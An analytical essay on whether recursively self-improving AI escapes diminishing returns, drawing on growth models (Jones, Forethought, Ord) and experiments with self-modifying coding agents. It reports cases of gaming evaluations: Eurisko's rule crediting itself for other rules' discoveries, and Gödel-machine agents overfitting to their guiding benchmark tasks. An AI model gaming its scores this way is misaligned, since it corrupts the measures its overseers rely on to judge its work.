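A system that relies on tests to improve needs harder tests as it gets better. Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the human range. An ordinary exam stops being useful when candidates get nearly everything right, because a perfect score doesn't distinguish a slightly better system from a vastly better one. A system guided only by such an exam would stall once it reached the top score, even if much better versions of itself were possible.

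The checker often doesn't need to be as capable as the candidate. Two versions of a chess program can play a match, and anyone who knows the rules can see which wins. A small program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. A clock can measure running time. The problem is therefore serious where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which is often true of long-term plans or new scientific theories.

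In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is on the easy side of this line. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work is defining measures that a system can't game, and that he had skipped this part. In response, Patel lists several measures of general progress: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. His list shows that useful measures exist, but not that they would remain hard to game after a capable system had spent thousands of rounds trying to raise its scores.

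*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which checkable skills were not enough for AI agents to do research well. Researchers gave the agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the people who had written the papers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They responded poorly to feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. This is good evidence about those agents, but it comes from a single summer in a fast-moving field, and their poor research judgement doesn't establish a limit on how far such judgement can improve.

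Even when each test is reliable, a change can make a system better at one thing and worse at another. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. The system must weight the two skills, and the weights partly determine what it becomes. The part of the system that evaluates changes also has nothing above it to evaluate changes to itself, a problem Yampolskiy credits to Hugo de Garis. One workaround is to give two versions of the evaluator equal resources, let each direct several rounds of improvement, and compare the results. But this takes several rounds to learn what a simple test would show in one, so improvement is slower and uses more resources.

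### Accumulating errors and self-understanding

Tests also miss bugs. Yampolskiy worries about those that do no harm when they first appear and so pass from one version to the next, as mild mutations do in living things. Enough of them might eventually combine to break the system or distort its judgement of later versions. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of adding a bug that mattered later, 100 rewrites would have a 63% chance of adding at least one.

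The calculation assumes that nobody ever finds or removes a bug. But a system can keep its old versions, revert when something breaks, and use new tests that earlier versions never saw. Errors in the part that evaluates changes are worse than others because they can make the system accept further errors. We should therefore expect a long unattended run to go wrong sometimes. The risk grows with the length of the run, but careful checking can slow that growth, so it implies neither a ceiling nor any particular rate.

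Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is the possibility that a system can never understand itself well enough to improve itself. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and because a more intelligent system is also more complicated, improving might make it harder for the system to understand itself. *Is there a model for RSI?* counters with a rough estimate that human genes contain 10⁷ bits of information relevant to the brain, while a person can learn 10⁹ bits, which leaves ample room for the instructions that built the person's own mind. Having room for the instructions isn't the same as understanding them, but an engineer can often improve one part of a machine without understanding the rest, and can test a change without fully understanding why it works.

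### Problems that have a best solution

Some improvements stop at a known point. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers. Researchers have solved the game, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play.

Matrix multiplication is a more important case, because most of the computation in training and running AI models is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Over several decades, mathematicians found methods that lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually.

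Andreas Maier reported the end of this search in November 2026, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, OpenAI had published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved that result independently. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. It also formalised the value in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The table gives the number of steps for *n* = 10,000, without the constant factors that also affect real running times.

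| Exponent | Steps for *n* = 10,000 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 trillion | School method |
| 2.37 | About 3 billion | Approximate record before October 2026 |
| 2.25 | 1 billion | Proved to be the lowest possible |
| 2 | 100 million | Impossible |

The history looks like ordinary diminishing returns. Lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.37 cut the number of steps in this example by a factor of about 330, and lowering it from 2.37 to 2.25 cut the number by a factor of three. An AI produced the proof that the exponent cannot go below 2.25, so a recursive system could lower it no further than an ordinary one could.

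But this lower bound covers only one operation, matrix multiplication. The exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become very large, so a method with the same exponent can still be several times faster in practice. A better training method might also need fewer multiplications to reach the same ability, or use a different operation instead. Showing that a whole system must stall would require a lower bound for every way of improving it, or one for the overall task. Nobody has proved such a bound for intelligence in general, and it isn't clear how to state one.

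### RSI Convergence Theory

Yampolskiy's RSI Convergence Theory predicts that if such an overall limit existed, all systems that improve themselves towards superintelligence would end up with the same design, whatever they started from. He expects this design to be a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent that would need infinite computing power to run.

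The argument is that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will eventually reach it, probably by different routes. They will then try to become faster by making their code smaller. Each will eventually find the smallest program that has the maximum level of intelligence, and if there is only one such program, they will all be identical.

Yampolskiy says that systems may not converge if intelligence is unbounded. They will also fail to converge if several of the best programs are equally short, or if the systems are specialised for different environments. It is doubtful, too, that optimising for speed would lead systems to the smallest program. Faster programs usually need more code and stored knowledge, so systems optimised for speed might move away from the smallest program. The shortest program for perfect chess, for example, examines every possible continuation and would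 run for longer than the age of the universe.

He calls the theory an intuition. Its most important assumption for the question of diminishing returns is that there is a ceiling. If the ceiling exists, even a perfect recursive system will stall when it reaches it, but the theory includes no reason to think the ceiling exists and no estimate of how high it would be.

### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

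The formal arguments still allow software to improve a lot, so much of the case for stalling rests on experience. Attempts to build self-improving programs go back to the 1950s. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall reports in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that these attempts failed so consistently that many researchers came to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s, came closest. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts. Eurisko could also change the rules of thumb that guided its own search, which made it recursive in form. Both programs did well at first and then, in Hall's words, "ran out of steam". Genetic programming reached a similar limit, because the number of possible programs grows much faster than the number a search can cover.

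Hall gives a general reason why self-improvement might always stall. Every learning system needs a built-in preference for certain kinds of answer, which researchers call an inductive bias. A weaker bias lets a system learn more kinds of things, but more slowly, and a system that could learn almost anything would be too slow for large problems. Any learner fast enough to be useful would therefore be confined to a limited area, where it would eventually run out of things to find. Animals seem to fit this description. Chimpanzees, for example, learn a good deal but will never build an artificial version of their own minds.

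Hall ends up rejecting the bootstrap fallacy, although people often cite him as a sceptic. His main counterexample is science. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a community of them can try many different ones and keep what works, and Hall sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He adds that evolution faced the same search problem as AM and ought to have stalled at single-celled life, but didn't. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but probably needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expects it to happen more slowly than many people imagine.

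Hall's two examples, science and evolution, are evidence for unending improvement, the weakest sense of escape. They are much weaker evidence that gains would hold up with fixed resources, because science has had more and more scientists and evolution had billions of years. Hall also forecast that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies. This weakens one reason for expecting a slow start, although writing code is a smaller achievement than doing the work of a scientific community.

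Hall has another argument for slow progress, which Yampolskiy takes from a 2008 publication. An AI trying to improve itself may do better to earn money at whatever it is good at and buy improvements from specialists such as Intel. Suppose an AI can earn $100 an hour and would need 1,000 hours to design a better memory system. If it can buy one for $20,000, it needs to work for only 200 hours. An AI that buys its improvements this way will improve at about the speed of the industries it buys from. Like Hanson's argument from Engelbart's tools, this counts against one isolated system racing ahead, but not against fast improvement across an economy in which the specialists use AI too.

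### Chollet on friction in science

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the best-known version of the argument from science in a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI's reply quotes much of the essay. Chollet thinks recursively self-improving systems are everywhere. For example, better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, and investors use their profits to make more profits. He argues that such systems usually improve in a straight line or an S-shaped curve, because speeding up one part soon makes another part the bottleneck.

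Chollet's main example is science, perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. New knowledge and better instruments help scientists make further discoveries, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. His 2012 essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, already described roughly linear progress in every field he knew. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he said progress meets friction because new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and because the cheap experiments have already been done, so the next ones need far more expensive equipment. He added that this was "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

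Yudkowsky replies that if bottlenecks always stopped compound growth, the world economy could not have grown exponentially. People notice bottlenecks and find ways around them. He largely agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but blames human institutions and brains. Every new scientist spends decades learning from scratch, while an AI could copy what it knows. People also combine their efforts poorly, as when Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people at chess in 1999, although they chose their moves together online with help from four strong players.

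These replies count against Chollet's claim that complex systems never grow exponentially, but less against the weaker claim that returns diminish. The economy has grown by adding people, machines and energy as well as ideas, so its growth doesn't show what a system could do with fixed inputs. If scientific progress has stayed linear while the number of scientists has multiplied, progress per scientist has fallen sharply. That would be a case of diminishing returns in a process that improves its own tools, although whether progress is linear depends on how one scores discoveries, and Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries rests on a judgement of how important their discoveries were.

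Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster, without giving them faster computers, might speed up progress only 50 times. This fits a simple model in which about 2% of the original research time went on things that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If that share were 50%, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Chollet and Yudkowsky can therefore agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how much they slow progress. Even in Yudkowsky's case, the 2% would eventually limit the speedup unless the system could shorten that part too.

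Chollet also argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, so a system can't keep increasing it. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yampolskiy uses the same theorem to argue that searching through all possible minds would be hopeless. Yudkowsky answers that the real world is not a random selection of possible problems. For example, a rule that learns from past flips works for almost any coin. After a few hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it predicts about as well as a rule that always assumes 73%, which suits only that kind of coin. Some methods are more general than others in a world with regularities, so the theorem doesn't rule out steady improvement in generality. It does imply that a system needs some information about its world before it can search efficiently.

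### Naam's estimate

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more recent sceptical case, based on measurements, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

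On the simplest reading, each improvement in AI currently leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, an initial gain of 10% brings another 2%, then 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. At a tenth, the total is about 11.1%. Feedback this weak makes progress a little faster but doesn't sustain it, so people would still have to produce most of the improvement.

The economist Noah Smith, whose blog carried Naam's essay, summarises its reasoning in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). According to Naam, AI can still only automate short pieces of research. Each increase in its ability should speed research up by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), published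 in October, adds that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would not offset this slowdown. That fits Ord's estimate that larger groups of agents use many more tokens to reach the same score.

Evidence from the following weeks has weakened Naam's claim about acceleration. In early November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up in late 2025 and guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup, though much of the underlying data is private. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, found an acceleration too. But they also found that each unit of progress required more research spending, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This supports Naam's point about diminishing returns.

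Faster progress doesn't by itself refute Naam's estimate of the loop. Suppose AI tools do half of the researchers' work almost instantly. Research then goes twice as fast, but this speed-up happens only once. For the loop to sustain itself, the resulting better AI would have to bring another speed-up of similar size, and then another, without more spending on people or chips. Naam says that better data is needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

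Patel thinks Naam's measurements describe a stage that is about to end. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems, in 88 hours. Patel expects AI research to progress similarly because it also has results that a computer can check. If he is right, estimates made while AI could do only fragments of research will be far too low for systems that can do all of it. But the comparison with mathematics is weakest where experiments need a lot of computing, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new way of training models may require training one.

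## The case that the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback

Economists who model recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually include the effect each side emphasises. Better AI speeds up AI research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

### Jones's equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, it reads:

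d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast efficiency rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Economists normally assume it is at most one, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

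The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes the team 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 17 and 24 months.

Whenever β is above zero, steady growth requires more and more research effort. Economists have found these ordinary diminishing returns in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it let the population grow exponentially, which supplied the extra researchers.

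### The threshold for acceleration

AI could supply the extra research effort instead. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They call this the core feedback loop. They measure the strength of each link by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

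Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% rise in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 1.2%. A 1% rise in efficiency then speeds up progress by 0.6% (0.5 × 1.2) through the core loop. The rise in efficiency also affects progress directly, through the self-feedback in Jones's equation, which is 1−β. If β is 0.5, this adds another 0.5%, for a total of 1.1%.

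The growth rate is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*. In this example a 1% rise in *A* raises the top of the fraction by 1.1% and the bottom by 1%, so the growth rate goes up by about 0.1%. The next rise in *A* pushes it up again. Growth therefore accelerates without any outside help when:

self-feedback + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on progress) > 1

If the total is below one, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. The threshold is one because at that value progress speeds up in proportion to the level already reached, which makes growth exponential.

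### Returns to software research

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether recursively self-improving software could escape diminishing returns with a fixed stock of computer chips. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast software has been improving with how fast research effort has had to grow to keep it improving. The ratio of these two rates, called the returns to software research or *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

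In Jones's model, *r* equals λ/β. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *L*^λ/*A*^β. This rate stays constant only if *L*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times that of efficiency. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as labour.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Replacing *L* with a multiple of *A* in Jones's equation gives:

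d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^λ × *A*^(1−β) = constant × *A*^(1+λ−β)

The exponent 1+λ−β is the total from the threshold condition, with λ as the strength of the core loop. It is greater than one exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being greater than one. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, so its values differ from these except at the threshold.)

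Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The second is 1.41 times as hard, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it. If *r* is 1.2, then λ is 0.6, and together they work 1.52 times as fast as before, so the second doubling takes 12 × 1.41 / 1.52, or 11.2 months. If *r* is 0.8, then λ is 0.4, and they work only 1.32 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 12.9 months.

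| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three doublings (months) | 12, 12.9, 13.8 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 11.2, 10.4 |
| Doublings after 5 years | 4.4 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Doublings after 10 years | 7.8 | 10 | 16 |
| Doublings after 14 years | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| Long run | Ever slower doublings | Steady exponential growth | Infinitely many doublings in about 15 years |

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and the times add up to 179 months, or just under 15 years. The two outer columns stay fairly close for years, and after five years the faster system is less than three times as efficient as the slower one. After 14 years, the slower one has improved about a thousandfold and the faster one about a trillionfold.

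With *r* at 0.8, doublings never stop, but the tenth takes nearly two years and the hundredth would take more than 900. Growth has no ceiling here because the growth rate shrinks by a fixed share every doubling, so it falls more and more slowly as doublings become rarer. In Chalmers's induction, carrying over 90% of each gain still led to a ceiling because the gains shrank by a fixed share every round.

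All three columns show unending improvement, which is escape in the weakest sense, but only the last shows self-sustaining acceleration. Whether gains diminish depends on whether they are measured in absolute units or percentages. With *r* at 0.8, the system adds more units of efficiency each year than the year before, but its percentage growth slows. So two people could agree that *r* is 0.8 and still disagree about whether recursive software escapes diminishing returns.

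Every column has positive feedback, and ideas get harder to find at the same rate in each, so we can infer little about the outcome from the presence of either. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* accordingly treats AI as one case of the general problem of when positive feedback makes growth accelerate.

The value of *r* also doesn't determine the initial speed of progress. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then jump, even if it slowed afterwards. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, a system with an *r* of 0.8 would double about nine times in its first year, a 500-fold improvement, even though its growth rate fell throughout.

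### Ord on growth without an asymptote

With *r* at 1.2, the equation predicts infinite efficiency in about 15 years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at that date. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use such equations generally expect them to fit for a while and then break down. Ord objects that even in theory, growth can be faster than exponential without having such an asymptote.

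This is hard to see in the usual models because they make progress proportional to a power of *A*. With a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. In Ord's counterexample, progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*, so the growth rate rises forever, but slowly enough that *A* is finite at every date. For example, if the logarithm of *A* doubles every two years, *A* goes from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and then 10 quadrillion over eight years.

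An equation like this could hold if there were *A* AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their total number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord reports that Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that the range of such equations is narrow. A little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would put growth outside that range.

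His second, more important argument is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains another. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity at a finite date.

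Suppose, in the example with *r* at 1.2, that a new system takes over only every six months and research speed stays constant in between. After 15 years, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about two million times. Each round now raises efficiency by more than 140%, compared with 33% in the first. The gains keep growing, so the acceleration is still self-sustaining, but efficiency does not reach infinity at any finite time.

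*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that such a stepwise process reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total length, so *A* doesn't reach infinity at a finite date even if each round multiplies it by 2^*A*, which would take it from 1 to a number with more than 600 digits in four rounds. If the rounds get shorter only slightly faster, with the *n*th lasting 1/*n*^1.01, *A* does reach infinity at a finite date, even if the gains are just 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

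A falling doubling time is therefore not enough. If each round takes six months and brings more doublings than the last, the time per doubling falls towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions because its AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, which halves the time they need for the next doubling.

The length of each round depends on what is being improved. Ord notes that designing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, improving how a company trains its models takes months, and an agent can redesign its own harness (the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) in seconds. But the fastest rounds change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Forethought points out that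 better algorithms have made training more efficient, so companies could use some of that gain to make training runs progressively shorter. This could keep progress accelerating for some time, but Ord thinks training time will eventually reach a minimum.

He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would start at the exponential rate human researchers achieve, speed up as automation shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as *A* approached some limit.

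Ord's argument is convincing against an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. It is a much weaker argument that recursive self-improvement would be slow or that its returns would diminish. He notes that even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Feedback through several sectors

So far efficiency has been a single number, but a feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can do so when other loops reinforce it. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general theory of these combined loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues use it to extend their own model.

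AI can become more efficient by needing less computation to train or less to run, and each kind of efficiency can help improve the other. More efficient training produces AI that is better at finding ways to run models with less computation. Running models more efficiently lets a company put more AI researchers to work on training. Suppose a 1% rise in either kind of efficiency speeds up its own further progress by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. Neither could accelerate alone, because 0.8 is below one. But if both rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so they accelerate together.

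The two links between sectors don't have to be equal. If each sector falls short alone, the links are strong enough when their product is greater than the product of the two shortfalls. Here both links are 0.3 and both shortfalls are 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If cheaper running stopped helping with training, one link would be zero, so the product would be zero and progress would fizzle out however strong the other link was. With more than two sectors, the general test is whether the matrix of all the elasticities has a dominant eigenvalue greater than one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth.

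Revenue can also create a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In the example with *r* at 0.8, the feedback is 0.2 below the threshold. Suppose that a 1% rise in capability increases a company's revenue by 0.5%, that the company spends the extra money on training compute, and that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%. This second loop adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

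This would let the AI industry escape diminishing returns, but not a program that improves itself on fixed hardware. It would probably be slower, since extra revenue has to be turned into chips and data centres before it can help. But it means an *r* below one doesn't rule out accelerating progress in AI as a whole. This is compatible with Hanson's objection to isolated projects like Engelbart's, because here too the growth depends on many parts of the economy improving one another.

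### Narrow and broad abilities

The core loop needs AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow ability from the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy, and those abilities might not keep up. Computers already outperform people at many optimisation tasks with a clear measure of success, and some AI research consists of such tasks. Skills that need data from outside the laboratory could improve much more slowly.

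Even if algorithmic progress accelerates, broad ability accelerates only if enough of the gain carries over. Suppose the total feedback in algorithmic research is 1.1, so that every 1% rise in efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.1%, but also makes broad ability 0.3% less responsive to efficiency. The growth rate of broad ability then falls by about 0.2% with each 1% rise in efficiency, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. The paper calls the change in responsiveness a "superelasticity", here −0.3. Adding it to the total feedback of 1.1 gives 0.8, which is below the threshold of one.

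A narrow acceleration could still matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It might become broad, for example if a narrow system found a way for models to learn new tasks from very little data. The model shows that narrow acceleration can happen without broad acceleration, but not that it will.

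Ord makes a similar point about measurement. If researchers score a system by how long it works, on average, between mistakes, the score could go to infinity on a certain date. That would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at the tasks measured, and it might still be bad at everything else. Ord thinks that even with unlimited computation, current methods might still fail at tasks where there is no clear way to rate the answers.

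### Where constant elasticities could mislead

The worked examples hold λ and β fixed, although there is no good reason to expect them to stay constant. Suppose instead that *r* starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 after each doubling, with β still at 0.5. The doublings then take 12, 11.2, 10.8, 10.8, 11.2 and 12 months. Someone who saw only the first three might expect an explosion, but progress is back to its original speed by the sixth.

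Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others. The parts that AI can't speed up then limit overall progress, just as waiting for experiments limits research, until AI starts to help with them too. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for instance, can at most double its efficiency. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken the loop in the same way.

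Human history may contain a growth spurt of this kind. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. He explained this by a feedback loop: more people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted supported more people. Extrapolating this pattern gives an infinite population at a finite date. But world population growth has slowed since the 1960s, largely because people had fewer children as they became richer. This weakened a link from technology to population that had been strong for a very long time.

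Constant exponents also rule out a complete halt. Ord notes that growth in a power-law model can slow but never stop, and that slightly different equations have a ceiling. Subtracting a term that is negligible at first but grows faster than the rest gives the same early progress, followed by a plateau. The endless improvement in the example with *r* at 0.8 therefore comes from the choice of equation, and the model can't settle whether software would keep improving forever.

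Measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth will eventually reach a vertical asymptote, because later feedback could be much stronger or weaker. An elasticity above one is some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one is some evidence against it. But if monthly growth rates kept rising in the pattern 10%, 20%, 30%, *A* would grow faster than any exponential and still never reach an asymptote.

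Substituting *A* for labour leaves out human researchers, who will do part of the work during any transition, although more complicated versions include them. It also assumes that AI becomes cheaper to run as fast as it becomes cheaper to train. And it increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says makes it a model of a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable if AI can already do everything human researchers do. If it can't, a million copies may all get stuck on the same problem, and the equation will overstate what they achieve.

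## Do gains build on one another when AI agents improve themselves?

In the previous section's equations, the outcome depends on whether a better system finds its next improvement quickly enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. Researchers have tried self-improvement with AI agents that rewrite code, retrain small models or edit their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Many of the agents improved a great deal, but the first successful change often brought most of the gain. Few of the experiments checked whether the system making the changes had become better at making them.

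To check whether an agent has become better at making improvements, one would give the original agent and the new one the same system to improve and the same budget, and see which improves it more. Even if an agent's test score rises after each of ten rewrites of its own code, the original agent might have found all ten changes just as easily if it had kept doing the rewriting. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that later versions can inherit more skill at tasks without inheriting a better way of improving.

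### From Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which could revise its own rules of thumb, rated each rule by the discoveries it led to. One new rule quickly reached almost the top rating. Lenat found that it did this by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried a similar idea with language models in the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). Its improver was a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of a piece of code and kept the one with the best score. They then ran the improver on its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The improver got better at improving code when it used GPT-4 but worse when it used the weaker GPT-3.5.

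A more recent experiment had a similar result. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes work by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process as it went along. This beat more rigid procedures when the model was strong but lost to them when it was medium. So letting a system redesign its own improver seems to help only above some level of ability, as defenders of recursion would expect. Neither experiment shows how long the gains continue above that level.

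The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that changes its own code and judges the changes by benchmark results. It keeps the variants in an archive so that later rounds can build on any of them, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. To test this, one experiment had the original agent write all the changes. Another removed the archive. Both versions did worse than the full system. The first result is direct evidence that gains can build on one another, at least for the length of that experiment.

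One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores a variant by how well its descendants perform, since a variant that programs well may not be the best starting point for further changes. Another, Hyperagents, puts the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes into one editable program, so that rewrites can reach both.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines alongside their own method, ELITE. All three started from the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines guided their search with results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs of each method.

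| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (the 60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

With DeepSeek, both Gödel machines gained more than 25 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing on two other coding benchmarks. The contrast was weaker with Qwen-3.7-Plus, where the machines gained 15 to 17 points on the guiding tasks and zero to 8 on the others, in one run each. A general improvement in programming should have raised all three scores, so much of the gain with DeepSeek was probably adaptation to the 60 guiding tasks. There is little reason to expect an agent that has only become better at those tasks to be better at improving itself.

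ELITE avoids this by never using task results. In each of ten rounds, it writes seven different changes to the same parent agent, compares the code, and combines the compatible changes in a new agent. It checks only that the new agent runs properly. Its gains carried over to the other benchmarks much better. But in the run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, while the next four added 5 points in total, and two of those four made the agent worse.

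Progress was steadier when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. That agent solved 43 of the 60 tasks at first, 44 after one accepted update, 48 after three and 50 after six. Differences of a few tasks could be luck, but the pattern suggests that a big first jump may partly reflect obvious faults in the starting agent. If so, the jump would be weak evidence of how later rounds of self-improvement will go.

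### CoEvoBench

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how gains arrive. It tested five leading language models in the role of AI developer. Each developer received a minimal harness and a small open model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. It had 24 hours to retrain the small model, rewrite the harness or do both, with four GPUs and $100 to spend on a larger model that could produce training examples.

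The small model had to learn five kinds of work: repairing software, using a computer terminal, operating apps, handling telecom service requests, and using tools over long conversations that require memory. Every researcher worked on each kind three times, making 75 runs with the main target model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The researchers could study one set of tasks in full and see their scores on a second. The final result was based on a third set, which they never saw.

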